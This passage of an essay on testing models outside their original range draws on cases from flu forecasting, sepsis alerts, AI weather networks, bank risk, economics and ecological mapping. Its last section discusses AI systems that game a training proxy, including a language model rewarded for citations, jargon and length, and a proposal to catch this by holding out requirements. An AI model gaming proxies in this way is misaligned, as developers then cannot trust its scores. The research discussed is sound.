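| 2014–15 | 0.34 | 0.12 |

Google's estimates were worse in every season, but only once by a very large factor, and they were available about a week earlier. Their errors also tended to persist from week to week, so Kandula and Shaman could correct each new estimate using the previous three weeks of estimates and official figures. This cut the squared error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13, and made the estimates more accurate than the first official figures. Adding the corrected estimates to a standard forecasting method also improved forecasts up to four weeks ahead in nearly every region.

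So the searches did contain useful information about flu, and the damaging mistake was to publish the model's output for years without adjusting it to the official data as they came in. The political scientist David Lazer and his co-authors, among the model's best-known critics, did not reject the approach either. In a published reply titled *Twitter* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014), they wrote that the model's problems were not inherent to big data.

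### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, whose software holds the patient records of many American hospitals, built a model that uses laboratory results, medication and other recorded data to score each patient's risk of sepsis. When the score passes a threshold, the software alerts the staff. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

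Researchers usually judge a model that predicts sepsis by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Epic tested its sepsis model at three sites and found AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63. At the threshold they studied, it caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a later study from two emergency departments in Houston, cites those two percentages as a reason to test the model more widely.

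In 1,000 such stays, about 66 patients would develop sepsis. The model would flag about 180 patients, of whom 22 would have sepsis, and it would miss the other 44 cases.

Michigan was not an exception. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three outside studies, covering 922,754 patients or stays, and found an AUC of 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across evaluations.

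A large part of the gap seems to come from timing, though distribution shift probably accounts for some of the variation, since hospitals differ in their patients and record-keeping. The model updates its score throughout a stay, and its inputs include medication. When a doctor who suspects sepsis orders tests and antibiotics, the score then rises. Evaluators who count scores from after that point credit the model with the doctor's own suspicion. Wong and colleagues found that the AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.80, well within Epic's range, when they included scores from up to three hours after sepsis began. Another Michigan study, in 2024, counted only scores from before doctors had begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis and found the model about as good as guessing.

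On this explanation, the developer's figure may have accurately measured whether high scores go with sepsis, but hospitals wanted to know whether the score would warn them of cases they had not yet noticed.

Epic later released a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 stays in four large American health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, a clear improvement on the first version. The study also found large differences between institutions, a low proportion of correct alerts and a heavy alert burden on staff.

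A model with a high AUC can still produce mostly false alerts because sepsis is uncommon. Suppose 3% of patients develop it, and a model catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging only 10% of the rest. Among 1,000 patients, it flags 24 with sepsis and 97 without, so about four in five alerts are false. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much each false alert burdens the staff, which the AUC does not measure.

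### Weather models and record-breaking extremes

Forecasting centres have traditionally predicted the weather by solving the equations of atmospheric physics on supercomputers. Since 2022, neural networks trained on decades of past weather have matched or beaten these forecasts on average, using a tiny fraction of the computation. Weather services want to use the networks for warnings, which matter most in conditions that are rare in the training data.

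Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested three leading networks, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, on weather outside the range of their training. They collected every case in 2020 in which the temperature or wind at a location broke its 1979 to 2017 record for that month. These included 162,751 heat records, counting each place and time separately. Over all land weather in 2020, all three networks had smaller errors than the leading physics-based model for wind, and all but Pangu-Weather did for temperature. For the record-breaking cases, however, the physics-based model was more accurate at almost every forecasting range.

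The networks mostly forecast heat records as too cool and cold records as too warm, and the error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. The forecasts behaved as if they had a soft ceiling near the highest value in the training data. The physics-based model also underestimated the largest heat records, but by much less.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, replied that the comparison was unfair. The networks in that study were trained to minimise squared error, which leads them to forecast the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36 or 42 degrees and the record is 40. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 39, which gives no warning of a record even though the chance of one is 50%. The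 physics-based model simulates one possible course of the weather, so it can forecast 42.

Testing only on days when a record occurred favours any model that forecasts extremes too often, so Zhang and colleagues also tested on days when a record was forecast. The physics-based model still did better. But this test also compared averages with a single simulation, so it does not answer the objection.

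Wessel and colleagues instead compared ensembles, which are sets of 50 or more forecasts that together represent the range of possible weather. They compared two newer networks with the main European physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. They scored the forecast probabilities of record heat with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for a record, 0 for none).

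| Ensemble | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 39–45% | – |
| Physics-based, with a standard statistical correction | 9–16% | 14% |
| WeatherGen (network) | 11–21% | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 (network) | 9–17% | 24% |

The networks were clearly better than the uncorrected physics-based ensemble. In the second row, a simple correction of the ensemble's average and spread removed most of its missed records, which suggests that they were largely due to overconfidence. The networks still had better scores after this correction.

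This evidence covers one year and one variable, and it depends somewhat on which data are treated as the truth. The two standard reconstructions of past weather agree on fewer than half of the records that either contains. The networks had a clear advantage over the physics-based ensemble when judged by one reconstruction, but the advantage was inconsistent when judged by the other. The networks again did better than the ensemble when judged by observations from 5,778 weather stations.

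### Storms stronger than any in training

A network that forecasts a record-hot day in London has been trained on hotter days elsewhere. Its success in London therefore does not establish that it can forecast weather more extreme than anything in its training data. Wessel and colleagues accept that their results do not settle whether it can.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this inference in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They trained copies of one network, FourCastNet, on several versions of the same weather history. One version left out every sample with a tropical storm of roughly Category 3 or above. Another left out the same number of samples at random but kept the strong storms. They had the trained networks forecast 20 Category 5 storms, the strongest kind.

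The network trained without strong tropical storms did as well as the others at forecasting ordinary weather, weaker storms and even the paths of strong storms, but it could not forecast the intensity of Category 5 storms. Stronger storms have lower air pressure at their centres. Category 5 storms in these data fall below 970 hectopascals, but this network's training data contained nothing in the tropics below 988, and its forecasts barely went below 980. When Sun and colleagues started it from a storm already stronger than any in its training data, it forecast that the storm would weaken. The network trained on randomly reduced data did about as well as the one trained on everything, so the smaller amount of data was not the cause.

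Average accuracy did not reveal the failure, because strong tropical storms are a tiny part of the world's weather. The experiment covered only one network and one kind of event, but its design is unusually clean because the experimenters controlled the training data.

Networks whose training data lacked strong storms in only one ocean did much better. They forecast many Category 5 storms there, apparently by using what they had learned from storms elsewhere. Networks may also have learned from other regions in the case of April 2024, when 60 millimetres of rain fell around Dubai in 12 hours, though the most in the training data for that area was 33. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, found that two networks, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast more than 50 millimetres five days ahead, while a third, FuXi, forecast less than 33. The training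 data included similar weather systems that had brought as much rain or more to other places. The researchers found evidence that the networks drew on those events, and none that they extrapolated from weaker rain near Dubai. Retraining the networks without the storms from elsewhere would have been a more decisive test, but the researchers did not do this, as it would have been very expensive.

Newer networks have quickly become better at forecasting tropical storms. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that WeatherNext 2 located storms better than the European physics-based ensemble in about 90% of 41 cases from 2025. But it underestimated their peak winds, while the physics-based ensemble's forecasts were within 10%. One reason is that the networks learn from reconstructions on a coarse grid, which understate the winds near the centre of a storm.

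In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by also training a network on the observed winds of nearly 5,000 storms. For storms from 2023 and 2024, its five-day position forecasts were off by an average of 230 kilometres, compared with 370 for the European ensemble. Its three-day wind forecasts were also 3.75 knots more accurate than those of a specialised American hurricane model. The US National Hurricane Center has begun to use it.

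Alet and colleagues say their results challenge the view that machine learning is poor at extremes, but the results do so only for extremes that resemble something in the training data. Their network had learned from the strongest storms on record, so its success is consistent with FourCastNet's failure when Sun and colleagues withheld such storms from its training data. Storms can also be unusual in ways other than strength. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather predicted storm paths better than physics-based models overall but did worse on rare storms that turned suddenly.

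### Value at risk

A bank's value at risk (VaR) is the loss that its trading positions should exceed on only a small, stated share of days. If the 99% daily VaR is $50 million, the bank should lose more than that on one trading day in a hundred, or two or three days a year. Banks check the model by counting these days, which they call exceptions. From the late 1990s, regulators let large banks use their own VaR models to calculate the capital they needed. Regulators were not concerned by up to four exceptions in 250 days, but presumed that a model with ten or more was faulty.

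*An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) found that the value-at-risk (VaR) figures of several large American banks were highly conservative before the financial crisis, meaning losses exceeded them less often than they should have. During the crisis, losses exceeded them far too often, and these exceptions came in clusters. Campbell's *A VAR, VAR better thing?* describes a surge in exceptions across the industry in the third quarter of 2007. The Swiss bank UBS reported 29 exceptions in 2007 and 50 in 2008. If its model had been right and the days independent, the chance of 29 or more in a year would have been less than one in 10²⁰.

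A different model could apparently have avoided much of this failure in the daily figures. O'Brien and Szerszen also calculated VaR from the banks' trading revenues with GARCH models, a standard method that raises the estimate of risk soon after markets become volatile. In the crisis these had fewer exceptions than the banks' own models, and the exceptions did not cluster. *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* (2017), a later version of the study, found that the banks' figures were too conservative again after the crisis. A model that adapts slowly would produce this pattern, because its estimates still rely on data from calm years when a crisis begins, and on data from the crisis after it ends. Slow adaptation does not explain why the figures were already too high before 2007. Perhaps the banks were being careful, since regulators penalised them only for having too many exceptions.

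Faster updating would have helped less with the positions that did the most damage, because their prices had hardly moved beforehand and a GARCH model responds only to price movements. UBS lost $18.7 billion in 2007 on investments linked to American mortgages. It later told shareholders that its risk models had relied on the investments' top credit ratings and five years of data from a mostly favourable period.

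Banks also set limits on each trading desk's VaR, which gave traders a reason to look for the most profitable positions within the limit. Suppose a trader sells insurance that earns a small premium every day but has a 0.5% chance each day of costing $1 billion. On 99.5% of days there is no loss, so the 99% VaR is zero, although the expected loss is $5 million a day. The limit would allow the trader to sell any amount of this insurance. Nobody knows how much of the mortgage lending that banks took on was due to this incentive and how much to a sincere belief that the investments were safe, and the count of exceptions can't separate the two.

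*Exceptions to the rule*, an article in the trade magazine *Risk*, reports that the exception count also could not predict bank failures or distress. VaR covers daily losses on trading positions, but a bank can fail because of losses on ordinary loans or because its lenders withdraw their money.

### Monetary targets

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, gave a paper in Sydney about Britain's recent difficulties with monetary policy. Economists, including Goodhart, had found a fairly stable relationship between how much money people held, their incomes and interest rates in data from the 1960s, so the Bank seemed able to control the growth of money by changing interest rates.

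In 1971 the authorities removed many of their direct limits on bank lending and relied more on interest rates. Banks could then compete for large deposits by raising the rates they paid, so higher interest rates no longer made people move money out of bank deposits, even though the old equations implied they would. M3, the main broad measure of money, consisted mostly of bank deposits, and it grew by roughly a quarter in 1972 and again in 1973. Goodhart remarked, half in jest, that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...".

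The remark fits later events better than the events that prompted it. In 1971 the authorities changed the rules of banking at the same time as their method of control, and the new rules alone might have broken the relationship. From late 1973, however, the Bank at times penalised banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast. Banks responded by arranging loans between their customers that did not appear on the banks' books. This held down measured money growth without reducing credit by as much.

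In 1980 Margaret Thatcher's government set a target of 7% to 11% for growth in a version of M3 and ended these penalties. Much of the hidden lending returned to the banks' books, and the measure grew by nearly 20%. Inflation fell from 18% in 1980 to under 5% in 1983, during a deep recession, though a government that trusted the old link between money and prices would have expected it to stay high.

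### The Phillips curve and Lucas's critique

In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips, who was born in New Zealand and worked in London, published a curve relating unemployment in Britain to the growth of wages. He fitted it to the years 1861 to 1913:

wage growth = −0.9 + 9.64 × u^(−1.39)

where u is the unemployment rate and both figures are percentages. At 5.5% unemployment wages stay level, and at 2.5% they rise by about 1.8% a year. Phillips then compared the curve with later data, and the years 1948 to 1957 lay close to it. Few economic models have passed a test on data from so long after the years used to fit them.

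Between 1961 and 1969, US unemployment fell from 6.7% to 3.5% while inflation rose from 1% to 5.5%, which looked like a stable trade-off. Some economists described this trade-off as a menu from which a government could choose, accepting more inflation in return for lower unemployment. But in 1975 the United States had 8.5% unemployment and 9.1% inflation, far from the 1960s pattern.

Edmund Phelps and Milton Friedman had predicted in the late 1960s that the trade-off would not last. Workers and employers care about what wages will buy, so they take expected inflation into account when they agree on pay. In a simple version,

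inflation = expected inflation + a(u* − u)

where u* is the unemployment rate at which inflation is steady and a is a constant. Let a be 1 and u* be 6%. As long as people expect no inflation, the data follow the curve "inflation = 6 − u", which looks like a menu. Now suppose a government uses it to hold unemployment at 4%, expecting 2% inflation. It gets 2% in the first year. If people then expect whatever inflation was the year before, it gets 4% in the second year, 6% in the third and 8% in the fourth. Letting unemployment return to 6% only stops inflation from rising further. The country then has 6% unemployment and 8% inflation, where the old curve implied none.

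Robert Lucas generalised the argument in 1976. The equations in an economic model describe how people behave, which depends partly on what they expect the government to do. A new policy can therefore change the equations economists used to evaluate it. Suppose past changes in income were mostly permanent, and households spent 90% of each increase. A model fitted to those data would predict that they will also spend 90% of a one-off tax rebate. But households that know the rebate is temporary will probably save much of it. Lucas stressed that a model can forecast well while policy follows its usual pattern and still be useless for comparing policies, so its forecasting record is no evidence that it can compare them.

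The events of the 1970s support this less strongly than textbooks often imply. Oil prices roughly quadrupled in 1973–74, which would have raised both inflation and unemployment whatever people expected. The historian of economics James Forder has argued that few policymakers ever treated the Phillips curve as a menu of inflation and unemployment rates to choose from. If so, their acting on it cannot have caused it to fail. Neil Ericsson and John Irons searched the literature in 1995 for tests of Lucas's critique and found virtually no evidence that the problem he described had been important in practice.

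Still, Phelps and Friedman predicted the breakdown from an argument about behaviour, when the data favoured the simple curve. That counts for more than an explanation made up afterwards. The critique is best taken as a reason to ask whether a new policy would change how people behave, though the change may well be small.

### Nudges

A nudge is a small change in how people encounter a choice, such as a reworded letter or a different default option. Many trials in academic journals reported large effects, and governments set up teams, often called nudge units, to use the idea widely. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared trials from the journals with all 126 trials, covering 23 million people, run by two of the largest American nudge units. On average, a nudge raised the share of people who did what it encouraged by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and 1.4 points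 in the nudge units' trials.

DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70% of the gap between the effects of nudges in published trials and their smaller effects when governments use them on a large scale. Journals prefer clear positive results, and a small trial can produce one only if its estimate is large.

This effect can be strong. Suppose every nudge really adds 2 points and journals publish only trials with a statistically significant gain. In small trials with a standard error of 5 points, an estimate must exceed 9.8 points to be significant, so the published estimates average about 12. In large trials of the same nudges, with a standard error of 0.5, the threshold is only about 1 point and the published estimates average 2.03. The published estimates from small trials are far too high because journals select for high estimates,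 which is an example of the optimizer's curse.

Most of the remaining difference comes from the kinds of nudge. For example, academics could more often approach people in person, while the government teams relied more on letters. On this evidence, the step from small trials to large ones did relatively little harm. The main error was to treat the published trials as a fair sample of all trials. When DellaVigna and Linos asked people to predict the nudge units' results, most overestimated them, but people who worked on nudges in practice were almost exactly right, presumably because they had seen the unpublished failures.

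The nudge study includes every trial the two units ran, so it also avoids the bias that affects the other cases in this section. The average effect was smaller than the effects reported in journals but still clearly positive, and sending a better letter costs very little.

### Contract teachers in Kenya

Trials run with a charity in western Kenya had found that pupils learned more when schools hired extra teachers on short contracts, whose renewal depended on their work. The Kenyan government then decided to hire 18,000 contract teachers nationwide. Tessa Bold and her colleagues arranged a trial within this expansion, in 192 schools across every province. They randomly assigned each school to get a contract teacher through an international charity, one through the government, or none.

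Test scores rose by about 0.18 standard deviations in the schools where the charity ran the programme, enough to move a pupil from the 50th to the 57th percentile. The effect was about zero in the schools where the government ran it with the same contracts.

This design helps show whether the failure came from differences in pupils and schools or from who ran the programme, which people usually have to guess. The charity's teachers were effective across the country, so any differences between pupils and schools elsewhere in Kenya and those in the original trials can't be the main reason. Differences in qualifications and experience between the charity's teachers and the government's also explained little. The remaining difference was who ran the programme.

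Bold and colleagues point to delays in the government's hiring and pay, and to politics. The teachers' union opposed the short contracts and campaigned for the government to give the new teachers permanent jobs, which it eventually agreed to do. Teachers hired by the government therefore had good reason to think they would keep their jobs however they performed, even though their written contracts were the same as the charity's. The evidence for the political explanation is less direct, because the researchers could randomise who employed the teachers but not how the union reacted.

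If they are right, Lucas's critique applies here too. The earlier trials were too small to give the union much reason to fight them, but a plan to hire 18,000 teachers on short contracts threatened its members' pay and security. Repeating the original trial in more schools with the same charity would have confirmed that the contracts worked but given the government no warning of what happened next.

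## How can a model be tested for use outside its original range?

New trials like the one in Kenya are slow and expensive, so testers usually start with results they already have. If the new use will involve the same kinds of cases in different proportions, they can reweight the old results to match.

Suppose a test set has 900 easy cases, on which a model is wrong 1% of the time, and 100 hard ones, on which it is wrong 20% of the time. It makes 9 + 20 = 29 errors in 1,000 cases, or 2.9%. If 80% of the cases in use are hard, the expected error is

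0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 20% = 16.2%

In effect, each hard test now counts eight times, because hard cases are eight times as common in use as they were in testing. The density-ratio bound alone would have allowed an error of up to 8 × 2.9% = 23.2%, since it doesn't depend on which cases the model got wrong. The reweighted estimate is less certain than the original 2.9% because it depends mostly on the 100 hard tests. Its 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points, compared with about 1 for the original.

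Reweighting assumes that the model's error rate on each kind of case stays the same, which would be false if, for example, the hard cases in use were harder than those in the test set. It also fails if the test set lacks some kind of case. Suppose that 10% of the cases in use belong to a third kind that nobody tested. A tester who doesn't know about them will still report an overall error of 16.2%, but the true figure could be anything from 14.6% to 24.6%, because the model's error on the untested kind could be anything from 0 to 100%. No weighting of the old results can narrow that range.

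Testers often use cross-validation, in which they split the data into parts called folds and test the model on each fold after fitting it to the others. *Cross-validation is insufficient for model validation* (Keevers, 2019) gives the example of a model that predicts people's incomes from data on men only. Its cross-validation results could be excellent, but they wouldn't show how well the model works for women, because every fold contains only men.

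### Leaving out whole groups

When testers hold out cases at random, they measure how well a model predicts new cases from groups in its training data. Keevers illustrates this with pupils' marks, which depend partly on the school. If testers hold out single pupils, the model can still learn about each pupil's school from the other pupils there. To test how well the model predicts marks at an unfamiliar school, they have to hold out whole schools.

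Suppose that school averages have a standard deviation of 10 marks, and that pupils' marks also have a standard deviation of 10 around their own school's average. A model that has learned each school's average will have a typical error of 10 marks for a new pupil at one of those schools. At a new school it can only predict the overall average, so its typical error is √(10² + 10²), or about 14. The share of variation it explains falls from 50% to zero.

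A model can rely on differences between hospitals instead of signs of disease. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. It had an AUC of 0.93 on new patients from those two systems and 0.82 at a third. Pneumonia was far more common in one system's X-rays than in the other's, and a network could identify almost perfectly which system an X-ray came from, so identifying the system was a good way to predict the diagnosis. Predicting this way also raises the score on a test that uses randomly chosen patients from the same two systems.

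Chemists who use models to search for new drugs have a similar problem, because their data sets often contain many slight variations on one molecule. They can group molecules by their central framework of atoms and leave whole groups out of the fitting. Forecasters fit the model to data up to some date, test it on what came next, then move the date forward and repeat. Keevers points out that even this assumes the underlying process is stable, and recommends treating cross-validation as an initial check and continuing to monitor the model once it is in use.

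Roberts, Lahoz-Monfort and colleagues (2017) warn that ecologists regularly ignore groupings in their data by time, place or evolutionary descent, and so seriously underestimate their models' errors.

When a model is tested on groups, the number of groups matters more than the number of cases. Testing on 10,000 patients from five hospitals gives only five tests of how the model does at a new hospital. The groups must also differ from one another in the ways that new ones will. Leaving out whole years would not have exposed the seasonal search terms in Google's flu model, because the flu season had fallen in winter in all of those years.

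### The dispute over ecological maps

Ecologists disagree about how to apply this advice to maps. They can measure a forest only in certain places, so they train a model on those places and use it to predict the rest. Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, showed how much a model's measured performance can depend on the choice of test.

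They used measurements of 11.8 million trees in five central African countries to calculate the forest's biomass (the weight of trees above ground) in about 60,000 squares, each one kilometre across. They then trained a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees, to predict biomass from satellite images, climate and terrain:

| Test | Variation explained | Typical error (tonnes per hectare) |
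|---|---|---|
| Squares held out at random | 53% | 56.5 |
| Whole areas held out | 14% | 77.5 |
| Predicting the average of the training data, whole areas held out | – | 82 |

The model did only slightly better than predicting the same average everywhere when whole areas were held out. Ploton and colleagues also removed all training data within a given distance of each test square. The share of variation the model explained fell from 50% with no gap to about 15% with a gap of 50 kilometres, and to almost nothing beyond 100 kilometres.

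Nearby forests tend to have similar biomass, in these data up to about 120 kilometres apart. If a model's inputs indicate roughly where a square is, the model can therefore predict that square's biomass by reproducing the values of the squares around it. The satellite and environmental data were enough to locate a square to within about 25 kilometres, and a model given only the coordinates predicted biomass about as well as the full model.

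Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) replied in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* that holding out whole areas is a poor way to measure a map's accuracy, because that accuracy is an average over the entire area, including the places next to field plots. They recommend probability sampling, in which every place has a known, nonzero chance of being selected for a new measurement. The errors at the selected places then give an unbiased estimate of the whole map's accuracy, even if some of them are close to the training data.

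To compare the methods, Wadoux and colleagues treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon as the truth, so they could calculate each model's real error. They drew 500 training points in a regular grid, at random or in clusters, and repeated each procedure 500 times. Testing on a separate random sample gave unbiased error estimates for all three layouts. Ordinary cross-validation was nearly unbiased for the grid and random points but underestimated the error for the clusters. Holding out whole areas overestimated the error, and removing all training data within 350 kilometres of each test point overestimated it severely.

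Both sides can be partly right. Suppose half of a map lies close to field plots, with a typical error of 56 tonnes per hectare, and the other half lies more than 100 kilometres away, with a typical error of 82. The typical error over the whole map is √((56² + 82²)/2), or about 70. Ordinary cross-validation would give 56, which is too low, and a test with a gap of 100 kilometres would give 82, which is too high.

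The African field data came in dense clusters with large gaps between them, and Wadoux and colleagues themselves found ordinary cross-validation too optimistic for data arranged this way. Their reply therefore doesn't justify the figure of 53%. It is a good reason not to take 14% as the accuracy of the whole map, but it doesn't refute the finding that the model could predict almost nothing far from its data.

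*Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) summarises the dispute. Researchers agree that a new probability sample is best. Later simulations have confirmed that ordinary cross-validation suits training points scattered at random over the map, while holding out areas suits predictions for a new region. Most maps fall between these cases, and researchers have not agreed on how to test them when nobody can collect a new sample.

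Linnenbrink and colleagues propose testing a model under conditions similar to those in which it will be used. They measure how far each place on the map is from the nearest training point, then split the data so that the distances between test and training points follow the same distribution. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) describes an earlier version of the method that holds out one point at a time. Matching distances means giving up the aim of making test and training points independent, an aim that Wadoux and colleagues had argued was incompatible with avoiding extrapolation.

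Linnenbrink and colleagues report that such methods give the most reliable estimates across different arrangements of data, though they developed some of the methods. The methods seem a sensible compromise, but distance is only a proxy for how hard a prediction is. If climate and biomass are related differently in an unsampled region, no way of splitting the existing data can reveal that difference.

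### Flagging unfamiliar cases

An average error for a whole map is little help to someone who wants to know whether to trust the prediction for one place. In 2021 Hanna Meyer and Edzer Pebesma proposed marking out a model's "area of applicability", the set of cases similar enough to the training data for the test results to apply. The method works as follows:

1. Put the model's input variables on a common scale, and give more weight to those the model relies on most.
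2. Measure the distance from the new case to the nearest training case, and divide it by the average distance between training cases.
3. Do the same for every case in the cross-validation, using the nearest case outside its own fold.
4. Flag the new case if its value is higher than any found in step 3, leaving aside outliers.

If a new case has a distance of 1.5 and no held-out case had a distance above 0.4, the tester has no evidence of how well the model predicts at that distance.

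The method assumes that the inputs include everything that matters and affect the outcome in the same way in new cases. It would flag a fertiliser dose of 5, even though that was the best choice. It would probably not flag the settings that lost the simulated chemical plant so much profit, because they were within the tested range. Nor would it flag the Kenyan schools where the government employed the contract teachers, unless someone had recorded the employer as an input.

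Conformal prediction attaches a range to each prediction. Suppose a tester measures the sizes of a model's errors on 99 held-out cases and sorts them from smallest to largest. If the next case comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so there is a 90% chance that it is no larger than the 90th error. A range extending that far above and below the prediction therefore contains the true value at least 90% of the time, even if the model is bad, though a bad model's range will be wide.

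This argument relies on exchangeability, so it fails under a distribution shift. In 2019 Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed how to correct for the shift by reweighting the errors, as with the easy and hard cases above. The new case also gets a weight, and because its error is unknown, the method treats that error as infinite.

This precaution matters when similar cases were rare in testing. Suppose that only 5 of 1,000 tests were hard, but 80% of the cases in use are hard. Each hard test has a weight of 160, and all the tests together have a weight of 1,000. A new hard case accounts for 160/1,160 of the total, or about 14%. A 90% range can leave out at most 10% of the total weight, so the method returns an unlimited range. This range is useless as a forecast, but it correctly shows that five hard tests are too few for a 90% guarantee. With 100 hard tests, the new case would account for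 less than 1%, and the range would be finite.

The repaired method requires the density ratio, which users normally have to estimate, and it assumes that cases with the same inputs have the same spread of outcomes as before. Its guarantee also holds only on average across cases. If someone searches 1,000 options for the highest prediction, the option they pick may well be one of the 100 or so whose true values lie outside their predicted ranges.

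### Would an inadequate model have failed?

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, argues that passing a test counts in a model's favour only if the model would probably have failed had it been inadequate. She calls such a test severe.

The measurements between 0 and 2 were not a severe test of whether the straight line in the fertiliser example was adequate up to a dose of 12. The line would have fitted them equally well whether yields kept rising at higher doses or collapsed. Similarly, Ploton's model would have predicted randomly held-out squares well whether or not it could predict anything 100 kilometres from its data. Holding out whole areas tested that ability more severely, and the model did badly.

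More data of the same kind may not show whether a model works outside its original range. Keevers describes an experiment in which all the fertilised crops grow in sunny plots and all the unfertilised ones in dark plots. In one model, sunlight has a fixed effect on yield, and in another it has none, yet both fit the data well. Thousands more such plots would not distinguish the two models, but a few fertilised plots in the dark probably would.

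The severity of a test can sometimes be calculated. Suppose a model counts as inadequate if it is wrong in at least 1% of cases. An inadequate model has at most a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting 100 random cases right, and at most a 5% chance of getting 300 right. A perfect score on 300 random cases is therefore good evidence that the error rate is below 1%, but not that the model is right about some rare kind of case.

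The discovery of Neptune was a severe test of Newton's law. An unknown planet could have been almost anywhere along the zodiac, the band of sky in which the planets move, so the chance of finding it by luck within a degree of the predicted place was about 2 in 360.

Bayesian critics such as Colin Howson object that severity ignores how plausible the claim was before the test. If only 1 in 100 models of some type is adequate, and inadequate ones have a 5% chance of passing, about five in six of the models that pass are inadequate. Mayo replies that how often other models are adequate is not evidence about this one. The critics have the better case when people screen many models and keep those that pass, as investors do with trading rules. But the calculation also supports Mayo's main point, because people learn less from a pass when an inadequate model could easily have passed.

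### Testing the options a model selects

When people use a model to choose, they need to know whether it is right about the options it selects. Take the scoring model that wrongly rated 1% of answers above all the others. Suppose a tester has it pick the best of 100 answers, repeats this 30 times with new answers and asks people to judge the 30 winners. About 19 of them will be overrated. In this case, judging 30 selected answers tests the model much more severely than judging a thousand random ones.

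The measurements also have to be new. A second trial of the winning wheat variety would average its true yield of 8 tonnes per hectare instead of 8.85, because the variety wasn't chosen for its luck in that trial. Shrinkage can correct for luck too, but a new measurement also reveals the model's systematic errors.

Testers should measure both the option the model ranks highest and the option people would have chosen without the model. If they measure only the model's top choice, they might reject a model that overstates every yield equally but still ranks the options correctly.

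They can also begin with a moderate step instead of the model's top choice. A farmer who tried a dose of 4 would get a yield of 24, but the line predicts 32.7. That gap is 13 times the largest error in the tested range, which would clearly warn the farmer, and the yield would still be higher than the 16 from a dose of 2.

Valiyev and colleagues checked their oil-well schedules against a full simulation. If engineers add the results of such a check to the training data and search again, they also need to check whatever the new search selects.

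Some choices can be properly tested only in real use. Keevers points out that buying or selling shares moves their price. A backtest leaves this out, even on data not used to choose the trading rule, so an investor who trades large amounts can learn the rule's true profit only by trading.

### Holding out whole requirements

Fresh measurements do not help if people are measuring the wrong thing. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) propose holding out some of the measures themselves, to address AI systems that get better at the proxy used to train them without getting better at what their developers want. Developers would replace the single proxy with many requirements, each specifying how to score errors, the mix of cases to score and the highest acceptable average error. They would train the system on some requirements and test it on others.

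One example is a self-driving car that learns by imitating human drivers. It can improve its average score by predicting routine driving slightly better while becoming more dangerous in rare emergencies. If avoiding collisions in emergencies is a separate requirement with its own limit, better routine driving can't make up for failing that requirement. Another requirement might be to stop fully at stop signs, which many human drivers don't do.

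Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove how many held-out requirements a test needs. The tester draws n requirements at random from the whole collection, scores the finished system on k fresh cases for each and accepts it only if it passes them all. If the system exceeds the limit by more than γ on more than a share ε of all requirements, its chance of acceptance is at most

e^(−nε(1 − e^(−2kγ²)))

Suppose the tester draws 120 requirements and tests each on 35 cases, for a total of 4,200 cases. A system that exceeds the limit by more than 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, on more than 5% of requirements then has less than a 5% chance of acceptance. A sample this small is enough because the tester needs to catch only one violation.

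Measuring how much worse the system does on requirements in general than on those used in training takes many held-out requirements. The simplest method that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua analyse needs about 14,000 to estimate this gap to within 0.05. A more refined method needs fewer cases in total, but they prove that, in the worst case, the number of requirements must grow with the square of the precision for any method.

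A good system can also fail the accept-or-reject test. If it only just meets a requirement, it will often fail by chance, so developers need to leave a margin on every requirement. If they use the failures to improve the system, they need a new set of requirements for the next test.

All these guarantees apply only to the collection of requirements the tester draws from. The language model that Sahoo and Shenk rewarded for citations, jargon and length would have failed a held-out requirement to give a clear yes or no, but only if someone had thought to include it. Many near-copies of one requirement can also make a collection look more thorough than it is. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that AI agents could write requirements and search for missing ones, though they warn that the agents may have the same blind spots as the system under test.

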